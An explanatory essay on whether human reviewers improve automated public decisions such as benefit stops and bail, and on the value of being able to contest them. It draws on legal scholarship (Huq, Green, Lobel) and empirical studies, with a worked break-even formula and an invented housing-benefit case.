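# Human judgment as the final check on automated decisions, and the value of being able to contest them

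## What a final human check is, and what it means to contest a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, such as whether someone gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or an account. The software may follow fixed rules or use a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases. A final human check is a person with authority to change the software's result, either before it takes effect or afterwards, on appeal. Some laws guarantee this check, the best known being Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK was due to lose its general right to a human decision in January 2026, according to the Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*.

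Governments and companies increasingly automate decisions without a final human check. People disagree about whether this harms those the decisions affect or only changes how offices work. They also disagree about whether being able to contest a decision matters in itself or only for the errors it corrects.

### One stopped payment, four arrangements

In an invented case, Ruth works in a school kitchen and receives housing benefit from her council. She has declared wages of £800 every four weeks. Two of her paydays fall in May, so her employer's payroll record shows £1,600 for that month. The council's software finds that this does not match what she declared and stops her benefit nine days before her rent is due. Under the scheme's rules, the council must average wages over the year, so Ruth still qualifies.

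The council could have placed its staff around that software in four ways.

- Advice. The software marks Ruth's file as probable undeclared income and recommends a stop. A caseworker reads the file and decides. She might look at April and June, or ring Ruth.
- Sign-off. The software decides on the stop, and an officer has to confirm it before the money ceases. Ruth's result sits in a queue with many others. The officer can override it, which means replacing it with a different result.
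- Appeal only. The benefit stops at once and Ruth gets a letter. A person opens her file if she asks for that, perhaps weeks after the rent was due.
- No person. Ruth fills in a form on the council's website, the software compares the same two records again, and she gets the same answer.

The last of these has happened to real claimants. *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, a now archived part of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, describes a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with slight discrepancies in their files. They lost wages and tax refunds without a chance to explain themselves or a review by a person.

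People who regret "the disappearance of human judgment" may have any of three changes in mind. When a council moves from advice to sign-off, its caseworkers stop forming their own view and start checking one already formed. When it moves from sign-off to appeal only, nobody reviews a file unless the claimant appeals, so any review comes after the harm. Ruth now has to start the process herself, with the rent unpaid. When the council removes the appeal as well, she loses the last person who could have changed the result. Someone could consistently think the move from advice to sign-off harmless and the loss of the appeal a grave wrong.

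An organisation's description of its own arrangement can mislead. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a person who accepts a recommendation mainly because a system produced it has, in effect, let the system decide. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. The tool was formally advisory, but the officers' role may have been closer to sign-off, or to no check at all.

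The same document suggests that software assessing welfare claims should treat a conflict between income records as a sign that the case is outside its competence, alert a member of staff and, where necessary, hand the case over. This fits Ruth's case closely. The mismatch would bring in a caseworker instead of stopping the money. So a council need not use one arrangement for all its claimants, and which cases reach a person may matter as much as having a person available.

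Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, criticises research and policy for treating human oversight as one generic thing. He distinguishes laws that require a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". These roles differ in their relation to the organisation that controls the automation and in who is accountable for it. The criticism seems fair, because a finding about an officer who clears a queue of results is weak evidence about a tribunal member who hears one appeal.

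### What a right to a human decision would give

Many governments have endorsed a "right to human decision" for important matters. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, counts the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among them. It distinguishes three forms that the right could take:

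- to contest an automated decision before a human reviewer
- to opt out of automated decision-making in favour of a person
- to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision.

Under a right to contest, Ruth could ask a reviewer to look at the decision after her payment was stopped. Under an opt-out, she could ask for a caseworker when she first claimed. Exclusion would keep software out of housing benefit altogether, even though Ruth might well prefer software that pays her the same day.

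The burden on the council differs just as much. Under a right to contest, it can automate every first decision as long as it keeps a review team. An opt-out requires enough caseworkers for everyone who uses it. Exclusion, read literally, forbids even the advice arrangement.

Actual policies tend towards the cheaper arrangements. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found 20 that prohibit or restrict "solely" automated decisions, meaning those without meaningful human involvement. Some of these, including the policies of Brazil, Québec and Uganda, permit such decisions but attach protections to them. A common protection is human intervention afterwards, which 12 of the 19 policies that the paper discusses under this heading explicitly include. A law against full automation may therefore leave Ruth with the appeal-only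 arrangement. The White House document went further, combining an opt-out "where appropriate" with human reconsideration on appeal. For high-risk matters such as sentencing, it also called for human consideration beforehand, which is a sign-off rather than an exclusion because the machine may still take part.

*The right to human decision* also notes that the line between human and AI decisions is often unclear and will blur further as the two mix. If Ruth opts out and her caseworker then reads a risk score off the screen, it is hard to say whether she got what she asked for. This problem is greatest for opt-outs and exclusions, which depend on sorting decisions into human and machine ones. A right to contest needs only a reviewer with the power to change the result, however it was reached.

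Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is harsher. He concludes that the right has failed on every motive people have given for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He still wants people involved "before, after, and above the loop", with better means to frame and contest automated decisions. His position shows that one can give up on the officer who signs off each case and still care a good deal about Ruth's appeal.

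### Contesting, and three things that resemble it

Contestability is the practical ability of a decision-subject, the person a decision is about, to challenge that decision and have it reconsidered. It overlaps with the final human check, but either can exist without the other. If an officer confirms the stop on Ruth's benefit and the council allows no appeal, a human has checked the decision but Ruth cannot contest it. Conversely, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that if people can invoke the GDPR's right to contest without also invoking its right to human intervention, an organisation could answer a challenge with a new decision that involves no human.

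Whether that counts as a real answer depends on how good the reconsideration is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", and asks for a channel that people can find, an impartial reconsideration within a set time, and an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. The web form that runs Ruth's two records through the same program fails this test. A different program that checked her paydays might pass part of it.

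Suppose now that Ruth writes to the council, and consider what it might send back.

It could explain that the payroll record for May showed twice the declared wage. That is useful and may tell her what to argue, but her benefit remains stopped. Explaining a decision is also less closely tied to contesting it than many writers assume. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* finds no rule in the GDPR that makes an explanation a precondition of contesting a decision, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that work on explaining AI systems is often vague about how explanations would help anyone contest a decision.

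The council could advise Ruth to ask her employer to pay her by the calendar month, so that the records match next time. Researchers call this kind of advice recourse. It sets out what a person could change to get a better result in future, and it treats the present result as correct. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking and cooperative. Contesting looks back at a past decision, and it is adversarial because Ruth believes the council got it wrong and the council may not want her to find out how. Recourse may be more valuable than contesting for a rejected job applicant who lacks experience. For Ruth it is faintly insulting, because she has done nothing that needs changing and the advice does not help her pay May's rent.

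Or the council could defend the software by writing that auditors have tested it and that it is right in 97 cases out of 100. Huang and Grote call this justification. It concerns the use of a system across everyone it affects, and it rests on the overall track record, which experts have to establish because ordinary claimants cannot. Ruth could accept this defence and still be one of the three people in 100 whose cases the software gets wrong. Conversely, a system that nobody should have deployed will still get many individual cases right. The burden of proof also differs, because developers and authorities have to show that the system is reliable, whereas the person who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case.

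Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which is narrower than the practical ability to get a decision reconsidered. They also assume full automation, because if a person had the last word, Ruth would need to know both what the software recommended and what the caseworker made of it. The caseworker can decide badly despite a sound recommendation, or correct a bad one. Adding a human may therefore improve a decision while making it harder to contest.

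### How little agreement there is

In 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper on AI ethics that included contestability as one of eight principles, and invited comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller studied the replies in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). Lyons read all 116 published submissions and searched them for terms such as "appeal", "redress" and "compensation", which left 65 that addressed contestability. These came from large and small companies, industry associations, universities and research institutes, individual academics, community organisations, three government bodies and six private individuals. Lyons then coded the relevant passages and grouped them into themes.

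Many submissions accepted contestability as a principle in its own right, mostly without saying why. Others saw it as a means to something else. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University held that accountability entails contestability, which matters only so far as it contributes to accountability. The Gradient Institute regarded it as an opportunity for people to exercise their autonomy. The categories overlap a little. Lyons and colleagues place a Monash University group among those who treat contestability as an end in itself, yet the group justified it by its consequences, saying that failing systems could otherwise go undetected for long periods.

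The submissions also differed on whether the reviewer has to be human. One consultant said everyone has a right to "a final determination made by a person". National Australia Bank worried that a person who remakes a decision may introduce bias and reach a result nobody can reproduce. A University of Queensland centre asked why it matters whether a person or an algorithm made a decision if its basis is sound and it can be appealed. Respondents also disagreed about what people should be able to contest. The government had proposed letting people challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm, and some respondents wanted to add its design, training data and effects on whole groups.

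They did agree that contestability protects individuals against a more powerful decision-maker, and most imagined contesting decisions through the complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts that already deal with human decisions. The study records a range of opinions but does not measure how common each one is. According to the study, the sample leans towards academia and business, and the people most affected by automated decisions are largely missing, so people in Ruth's position probably did not respond.

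The disagreement has practical effects. Lyons and colleagues note that an organisation cannot easily skip contestability if it is a principle in its own right. If it is only a means of serving another principle, such as transparency, the organisation may choose a different means. For example, a company might publish an explanation, declare itself transparent and treat appeals as optional.

### Three kinds of value

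Philosophers have terms for what divided the respondents. A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about. An umbrella is valuable because it keeps someone dry, so it has little value where it rarely rains. A thing has intrinsic value if it is good in itself. The pleasure of hearing a favourite song is a common example. A thing has constitutive value if it is a necessary part of something valuable. Keeping a friend's secrets is part of being a good friend, not a means of producing the friendship, so nothing else could replace it.

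Suppose the council replaces Ruth's human reviewer with a program that is at least as accurate and answers the same afternoon. If the reviewer had only instrumental value, and that value lay entirely in accuracy and speed, Ruth has lost nothing and has probably gained. If the reviewer also had other useful effects, such as making the council more careful with its first decisions, whether Ruth is worse off depends on whether the program has those effects too. These are questions of fact, and the answers could differ between housing benefit and parole.

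If having a person decide is good in itself, Ruth has lost something even though her rent is paid and she never learns of the change. The loss might be small, and the gain in speed might outweigh it.

The result is less obvious for constitutive value. Perhaps treating Ruth with respect includes letting her put her side to someone who can be moved by it and who has to answer for the outcome. If so, paying her the correct amount sooner does not make up for the missing hearing. An automated appeal might be enough if respect requires only that Ruth can challenge the decision and receive a reasoned answer, but no improvement in the software will make it enough if respect requires that a person hear her.

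The check can have more than one of these values, and a sign-off may have different ones from an appeal. An officer who confirms Ruth's result without her knowledge gives her no hearing, so the case for keeping that officer depends heavily on the errors he catches.

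## Whether a human reviewer catches the machine's errors

The officer who reviews the stop on Ruth's benefit can also make mistakes, either by approving a wrong stop or by cancelling a correct one. Whether his review reduces the council's wrong decisions depends on how often he makes each mistake and how often the software is wrong.

### When sign-off reduces error

Let e be the share of the software's results that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the officer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct results that he wrongly overrides. The errors he misses come to e(1 − c). The errors he adds come to (1 − e)f, because he can only spoil a result that was right. The error rate after review is therefore:

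e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only when c·e is greater than f(1 − e), that is, when he corrects more results than he spoils. Suppose he catches half of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct results. For every 1,000 files, he would do the following.

| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors he corrects | Correct results he spoils | Wrong after review |
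|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5.7% | 57 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 56.8 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29.4 | 39.4 |

In every row, the reviewer corrects half of the software's errors (c = 50%) and wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions (f = 3%). His review lowers the error rate of the worst software from 10% to 7.7%, but raises that of the best from 2% to 3.94%. It leaves the error rate unchanged when the software's own error rate, e, equals f/(c + f), or about 5.7%.

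For yes-or-no decisions, sign-off reduces error when more than half of the officer's overrides are right. This holds at a 10% error rate, where 50 of his 77 overrides are right, but not at 2%, where only about a quarter are. A council could reopen a sample of overridden cases to learn whether its sign-off reduces error, without finding all the errors the officer missed.

The formula counts every error equally, but a council might reasonably weigh them differently. A wrongful stop can leave Ruth in arrears, while a wrongly cancelled stop costs the council money it may recover. If the council counts a wrongful stop as five times worse, the break-even point falls to about 1.2%, and the same officer is worth keeping even with the best software in the table.

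Weighting some errors more heavily than others changes the threshold, but there is still one. If catching errors is the only value of sign-off, that value shrinks as the software improves, because even a perfect reviewer can remove no more errors than the software makes. At a 2% error rate, an officer who catches half the errors adds more than he removes once he spoils more than about 1% of the correct results. His own rates may also change as the software improves, since the remaining errors may be harder to spot or he may learn to override less. The main exception is a reviewer who has information the software lacks. An officer who can see Ruth's payslips and notice two paydays in May might catch errors of that kind however good the software is at comparing monthly totals.

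### Reviewers who defer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, lowers c. It can lead people to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* compares what 41 policy documents ask of reviewers with research on how people use automated systems, and concludes that the vast majority of the evidence goes against the policies. In one of its examples, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

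Some of the policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that reviewers should understand the system, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree. Green doubts that this solves the problem. Explanations of a system's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

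In Catalonia's prisons, a system called RisCanvi rates an inmate's risk of reoffending, and a member of staff presses one button to validate the rating or another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the people it flags go on to reoffend (a positive predictive value of 18%). The agreement figure presumably includes many low-risk ratings that were right, and it does not show how often staff question a high-risk one.

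*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment in which 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how well American high school students had done in a national maths test. The researchers knew the actual results, so they could check how accurate each prediction was. Participants saw nine facts about each student and chose whether to take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had picked the estimates so that those from the two sources were almost identical. For 108 participants, the chosen estimate became their answer, while the other 184 could adjust it first. Everyone earned more for accurate answers.

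Being able to adjust the model's estimates increased how often people chose to use it from 66% to about 73%, but it also slightly increased their average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates. They adjusted the worst quarter less often than the better ones (60% versus 64%), and when they did change one of the worst, they moved it less.

The loss of accuracy is small. Reviewers saw only the facts that the model had used, and they got no feedback on their performance. They had no more basis than the model for spotting a student who scored far above what those nine facts suggest. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to second-guess a model from the same data, but weaker evidence against review by a caseworker who can ring the claimant. The participants still strongly favoured keeping a human in the loop.

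### Reviewers who override

American bail judges know the cases better than those students did, and they often reject an algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive scores for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain.

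A judge might override that recommendation because she wants to release more people in general, and that preference isn't evidence of how accurate she is. The researchers therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 70% of her defendants, they compared the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested with the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores.

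Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. Cases in the city reach judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge releases people much like those a strict judge detains. The researchers used these differences in leniency to estimate the missing outcomes.

At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random. These figures depend heavily on the estimates for detained people. Without the random assignment, the data would fit any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. Several other estimation methods gave similar results.

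The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues think they did better because of how they used information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

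Extra information can make a reviewer's decisions worse. The caseworker who phones Ruth may learn about her paydays, or may dislike her tone of voice. Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Overrides like these introduce bias even if the score has none.

Bail is also an unusually clear case, because the law in that city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. But a judge deciding a sentence may properly consider things that a risk score leaves out. If she departs from the score for one of those reasons, a study that measures only reoffending will wrongly count her decision as a mistake.

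### The wider evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of over a hundred studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost performance on decision-making tasks and gained on tasks that involved creating something. Adding people made the results worse where the AI was better than the people, but elsewhere the combination did better than either alone.

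That last pattern is roughly what the break-even formula predicts. But the software alone is a demanding comparison, because a caseworker using the software may do worse than it does alone and still do better than they did without it. It is the right comparison for a council that already has the software and is deciding whether to drop human sign-off.

A small recent experiment allows a rough estimate of c and f. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates with profiles adapted from real criminal records. The researchers made the AI's advice wrong exactly half the time. Participants were right in 60.2% of cases without advice and 59.4% with it, a difference that was not significant.

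They followed the advice 58.9% of the time. Together, these averages imply that they rejected about 51% of the wrong advice and about 32% of the right advice. At those rates, a reviewer would improve decisions only if the machine was wrong in more than about 39% of cases. People would probably reject less advice from a system that was usually right, but the 3% in the council example may well be too favorable to the officer.

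Daish and colleagues also tested whether a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias made people fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 points without AI and 11 points with AI and the chart. However, each person made only 8 decisions without AI and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. At 60% accuracy, chance alone would give an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions and about 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation and decided that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter, but by this arithmetic they may account for most of the improvement.

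### Checking the work of a language model

The systems discussed so far produce a score, a match or a recommendation. Large language models can also summarise a file or write the assessment that a decision is based on. Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of such work is often incoherent. Their preprint, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, is about policing and has not yet been peer reviewed.

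With a narrow tool, they say, the human and the machine do different jobs. The tool produces a risk score with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether it makes sense given what else she knows, without having to repeat the calculation. A language model, by contrast, does the analysis that she would have done. To find an error in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself. The model saves her little work if she does this every time, but she hasn't really checked its analysis unless she does.

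Suppose Ruth's council has a model summarise a 60-page file for the officer. The summary reports her declared wages and the payroll figure correctly, but leaves out a letter in which her employer explains the four-weekly pay. The officer can check every sentence of the summary against the file and find nothing wrong. He will discover the omission only if he reads the whole file. He also cannot rely on the model's account of why it reached its conclusion. Relins and Birks cite research showing that such accounts often do not reflect what determined the output.

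Their argument goes too far if it means that checking always takes as much effort as doing the work, since an officer can look up a quoted date or add up a column of figures in seconds. It holds best for omissions, emphasis and overall judgement, which matter a great deal in a summary of someone's circumstances. An officer who confirms only what is on the page may catch nearly all the invented facts but almost none of the omissions.

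Reviewers may catch even fewer errors after using a system for a long time. AI agents carry out many steps of a task on their own and ask a person for permission along the way. People who repeatedly face these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on other people's studies. The paper cites research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests.

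Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready she is to step in when it fails. If they are right, the accuracy a council measures in its reviewers' first month may no longer hold two years later.

### Giving reviewers a better chance

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that much of this research tests it under poor conditions. An officer who clears a long queue using the same data as the software is unlikely to catch its errors. He might do better if he had evidence of his own and enough time to use it, and reviewed only the cases where the software is likely to be wrong.

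Independent evidence has the most support as a way to help reviewers catch errors. It seems to explain the best bail judges' results. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of radiologists, in which an algorithm's predictions made diagnoses more accurate on average only when the doctors also had contextual information about the patient. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score helps staff choose which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Green cites an evaluation that found staff there were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. He treats this finding as an exception, but it comes from real cases rather than a laboratory.

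Reviewing only selected files can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose the software with a 2% error rate stops 40 payments in every 1,000 files, and all 20 of its errors are among them. The officer who reviewed everything left 39.4 wrong results. If he reviews only the stopped payments, he corrects 10 errors and introduces 0.6 new ones on average, which leaves 10.6. He also has 25 times as long for each file. Half of the results he reviews are now wrong, so even a mediocre reviewer helps. This works only if the council can tell which files are likely to contain errors. It can when income records conflict, as Ruth's did, but if the software made a mistake with high confidence in an ordinary-looking file, the officer would never see it.

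More time helps only if reviewers use it well, and greater pressure to get decisions right does not guarantee that they will. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they reverted soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation is more promising. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions, though he doubts that any design will fully solve the problem, because judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one.

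He also thinks a weak check can do harm beyond the errors it adds, by making a bad system look safe to use. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Almost any reviewer would pass the break-even test with such a system. But a reviewer who caught half of its errors would still leave about 48% of the results wrong, so a council needs to look at the remaining error rate as well as the improvement.

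Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, publish evidence that their form of human oversight works, and win public approval before they start. Ruth's council could gather some of that evidence in a trial by reopening a sample of the stops its officer cancelled and counting how many he was right to cancel.

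## The argument that only the quality of decisions matters

Suppose the council runs that trial and finds that its officer cancels more correct stops than wrong ones, so it ends the sign-off and its decisions improve. On one influential view, claimants have lost nothing, because only the correctness, speed and consistency of decisions matter, and human involvement is valuable only to the extent that it improves them.

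The view is strongest when we consider the people harmed by less accurate decisions. Imagine that Ruth must choose between two councils before she knows anything about her own claim. Caseworkers at one council get 60 claims in every 1,000 wrong, while software at the other gets 20 wrong. With the caseworkers, 40 more people in every 1,000 get the wrong result, and some of them may lose their homes. It would be hard to tell them that a caseworker's attention made up for it.

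Caseworkers also disagree with one another, so a result can depend on who handles the case. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a study of asylum cases in which the relevant facts explained only about a third of the outcomes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this unwanted variability "noise". He argues that algorithms can remove it, and can also reduce bias because they don't take mental shortcuts, though he accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination too. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, quote him as an example of what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which they criticise.

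Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the courts, recommends "outcome-thinking", which means asking what people want a court to achieve before asking whether that requires a human judge. Eugene Volokh took this approach to its limit in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that if software reliably writes opinions as persuasive as those of good human judges, we should accept it as a judge, however it arrives at them. But a persuasive opinion, like the summary of Ruth's file, can leave out a decisive document.

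### Why the timing of human judgement matters

Huq's article is the most systematic defence of the view in law. He limits his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data to make good predictions, such as welfare, bail and some parts of sentencing. He doubts that machines can judge hard cases, because those call for moral judgement.

Huq takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show why people need a right to a human decision. Before testing that idea, Huq rejects two assumptions that make the right look easier to justify than it is.

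One argument is that machines are more opaque than people. He replies that nobody can see into another person's mind either. We manage because we can guess what others believe and question them afterwards, and engineers can examine a machine by keeping tamper-evident records of what it did, or by changing one fact in a case to see whether the result changes. He concludes that neither people nor machines are more transparent in general. That may be right for an auditor, but Ruth can ask a caseworker what went wrong, whereas she can't rerun the council's software with different paydays unless the council lets her.

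People exercise judgement in every automated system, contrary to the other assumption, that some decisions involve none. Someone chose to have the council's software compare monthly totals. In machine learning, people also choose the type of model and the data it learns from, and they maintain it once it is running. A right to some human involvement would therefore be worthless, since every system already satisfies it. Huq thinks the right makes sense only as a demand for human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. Anyone who defends it must explain why Ruth is owed a person's judgement in June, when programmers exercised theirs years earlier on cases like hers. Without that explanation, he says, the demand is little more than an aesthetic preference.

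### Four possible grounds for the right

The simplest way to judge the quality of decisions is by their accuracy across the whole population. Huq points out that American law does not promise anyone a correct decision. Juries convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that accepts some wrongful convictions, and the law requires only that a procedure keep its overall error rate acceptable. Where people and machines can do the same task, he thinks machines will often make fewer errors. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that following an algorithm could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. A machine's errors may fall more heavily on one racial group, which he considers a serious problem, but human errors can do the same and may be more numerous.

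Huq also considers that the person a decision is about may want to take part even if it changes nothing. He doubts that the law gives this interest much weight, and he thinks that a human decision may be less dignified than an automated one. In a benefits interview, a powerful stranger may examine the applicant's failings, perhaps hurriedly or with dislike. Users of an automated therapist called Woebot have said they find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Huq also suspects that today's discomfort with machines will puzzle our children. He adds that nobody has a right to mercy, if that is what the person really hopes for.

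She may also want to give information or reasons that could change the result. This is the ground that fits Catherine Taylor's case, and Huq puts the most effort into answering it, with three main replies.

Huq argues that adding a person can increase errors overall, as the studies of human overrides suggest, and that undeserving people will appeal as well as deserving ones. He also compares the guidelines for American federal sentences to a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is evidence that discretion creates noise, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare with. Huq also concedes that a disparity does not by itself show that a system is flawed.

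His next reply is that many legal rules fix in advance which facts count, so a claimant's further reasons are irrelevant. That is true if Ruth pleads that she is a good tenant. But the rule that the council must average wages over the year makes her two paydays decisive, and the software ignored them. Even when a rule excludes new considerations, the program may not have properly applied the ones it includes.

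Huq's best reply is that if a system lacks a relevant fact, the government should improve the system instead of correcting its results one at a time. Restoring Ruth's benefit helps one person, but changing the software to average wages over the year helps everyone whose employer pays every four weeks, including people who would never have appealed. Scarce staff time may well do more good if it is spent on the software. Still, the council has to learn about the fault before it can fix it, and the repair won't pay Ruth's rent for May. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help reveal faults, but he prefers audits.

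Huq also considers whether the government owes people a certain kind of decision, whatever its effect on them. It might owe them reasons. He answers that governments often act without giving any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which its designers supplied in advance. The government might also owe people treatment as individuals rather than as members of a statistical group. Huq replies that good human judgement also relies on generalisations, and that a program can use facts about the individual.

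He sees some merit in this last complaint and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If they both turn out to be wrong, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have poor eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depends on what was on the screen. Penalties based on evidence like the owner's don't deter anyone, because people receive them whatever they do.

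Huq thinks this gives individuals little to object to, because deterrence is the state's interest and most government uses of machine learning predict the future instead of assigning blame for the past. This seems to dismiss individuals' objections too quickly. Suppose the council had stopped Ruth's benefit because kitchen staff often fail to declare income. Being honest would not have spared her the penalty, so she would have a complaint of her own. But her complaint would be about the evidence, and a program that checked her actual wages would resolve it as well as a caseworker could.

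The remaining argument for human decisions concerns the effect of automation on everyone else. Human decisions are slower and more expensive, which can discourage governments from using a power too freely. Huq gives the example of a drone that can kill without anyone's approval. Human discretion also lets the law adapt, and machine learning may give more power to organisations that are already powerful. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals acting separately can do much about them by choosing whether to demand a human decision. He would rather audit the systems or break up the concentrations of power directly.

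### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who apply it to a forecaster if, for example, the events she rates 70% likely happen 70% of the time. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, and people should be able to enforce the right in court.

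Under this right, a claimant would have to prove that the system was flawed. Huq says the most pertinent question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. Ruth might win by showing that the software routinely misreads four-weekly pay. To show that, she would probably need other claimants' records or an expert with access to the program, but she has only her own payslips. If the software met the standard but got her case wrong, the right would not help her.

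This replaces contesting with what Huang and Grote call justification, which means defending a system by its overall record. Ruth's council could allow both kinds of challenge. Huq's objection to this is largely about cost and added errors, so it is weaker where a check is cheap and reliable, such as looking at two dates on a payslip.

The law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He argues that if machines do better "along relevant dimensions", there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse human decision. He adds that many people already prefer dealing with software. Customers who use eBay's automated dispute system are more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. This evidence is only suggestive, because frequent traders have more disputes and would be more likely to return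 anyway. Customers who dislike eBay can also shop elsewhere, but Ruth has only one council. Coglianese's comparison with human offices that leave people waiting years for a decision is more persuasive. He expects that people may eventually stop calling for human decisions and call for a right to machine decisions instead.

### When automation might be compulsory

Some scholars already make that call. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, that organisations should have a duty to use it, and that the law should sometimes forbid human intervention. She complains that lawmakers examine the risks of AI on their own and rarely compare them with the risks of leaving people in charge. Her comparison would cover six things:

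- how well each performs now
- how many people each can serve
- how easily each can be explained
- how easily its failures can be traced
- how much each is likely to improve
- who is liable when it goes wrong.

This argument is a useful corrective, because a legislature that bans a safer system is responsible for the accidents the system would have prevented, even if nobody can name the victims.

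Lobel's examples don't all support a ban on human intervention, though. She points out that aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if, among other conditions, they are on autopilot. But trained pilots remain in the cockpit. She also cites a study in which algorithms improved child welfare investigations, but those algorithms assisted caseworkers rather than replacing them.

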